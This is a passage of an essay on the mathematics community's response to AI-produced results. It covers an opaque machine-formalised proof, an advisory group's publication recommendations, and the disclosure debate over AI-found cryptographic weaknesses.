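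AGMAI's two categories don't fit this proof well. Alpöge seems to understand the strategy, but no person fully understands the argument, so it belongs with the papers that nobody understands yet. A company is supposed to use a model to improve the exposition of such a paper before releasing it. AGMAI's members thought substantial improvements would be easy, and they may be right about many short proofs. Alpöge's experience suggests that they were too optimistic about 17 million lines of Lean, at least with the models available in November.

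Publishing seems a better choice than waiting for a readable version. If he had waited, mathematicians would have kept trying to prove something he knew to be true, and rumours might have set off another race. He was also open about what was missing. But the proof still needs an organised effort to extract its main ideas, and Anthropic has as much reason to support one as OpenAI has to do so for its own results. Anthropic had at least joined the Simons Foundation's effort a month earlier.

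### When a result is dangerous to publish

On 5 December 2026, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected.

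AGMAI wants significant results made public as soon as possible, but in this case that could help attackers before anyone has replaced the weak algorithms. The well-established practice in computer security is to tell the people who can fix a flaw and give them time before publishing it. Mathematicians could reasonably accept the same delay for a theorem that would let criminals read private messages. AGMAI's word "responsibly" allows for this, though the recommendations don't discuss the case.

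The discoveries also create a problem for AGMAI's first request, because the companies made them while testing unreleased models. If the companies had released the models before trying them on hard mathematics, a customer might have found the weaknesses first. A company needs to know what a model can do before releasing it, and the mathematics behind cryptography is an obvious thing to test. AGMAI could allow such tests and still ask companies not to race to solve famous problems like Navier–Stokes, which pose no comparable danger.

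When a theorem is kept secret, outsiders can't build on it, and the people whose earlier work led to it get no credit. A company could also call a result sensitive because it is commercially valuable. Independent experts can help with part of this by checking a result without publishing it. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A fixed date for releasing the full argument, extended only if outside experts agree, would make the exception harder to abuse.

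Few theorems will need such an exception, but it may not always be obvious which ones do. The ten results that OpenAI published openly in August included work related to lattice cryptography, the basis of several newer encryption standards.

### What mathematicians and public bodies did

Mathematicians responded to the declaration mostly by organising. AHM recruited members, the two Harvard summits made recommendations, and AGMAI began to advise companies. None of these groups can require a department or journal to change anything. They also rely on some of the same people. Wood helped organise the September summit on doctoral education in the same week that OpenAI's plans for a board became AGMAI, and Tillmann serves both AGMAI and the IMU. These people can spread ideas quickly between groups, but they are all established professors, and students and postdocs have the most to lose.

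It is less clear what public bodies have done since September. The IMU had endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* in June, when Tillmann said that mathematics "is, and should always remain, a profoundly human endeavor", according to Gizmodo. The London Mathematical Society published a summary of it. Both responses predate the medalists' declaration, so they are evidence of concern among mathematical societies but not of that declaration's influence. Tillmann's place in AGMAI also doesn't make its recommendations IMU policy.

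The Simons Foundation gave the most substantial response of any funder, but it is a private foundation that had supported mathematics for decades, including the development of Lean, so it hardly counts as society at large. People from government attended Harvard's research summit in October, but its recommendations were addressed mainly to mathematicians.

The medalists' declaration proposes no specific action for governments, whereas the Leiden drafters had at least asked them for regulation and public laboratories.

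Wood told The Harvard Crimson that the opportunities and risks in mathematics are "a microcosm" of those in the rest of society, a resemblance the medalists also described. When the reporter asked about wider limits on AI, she said she wasn't expert enough to comment. That was a sensible answer for a mathematician, but it leaves other professions to take up the comparison. One of the few clear examples so far is a satire that Gambhir, a physicist, wrote for a mathematician's blog.
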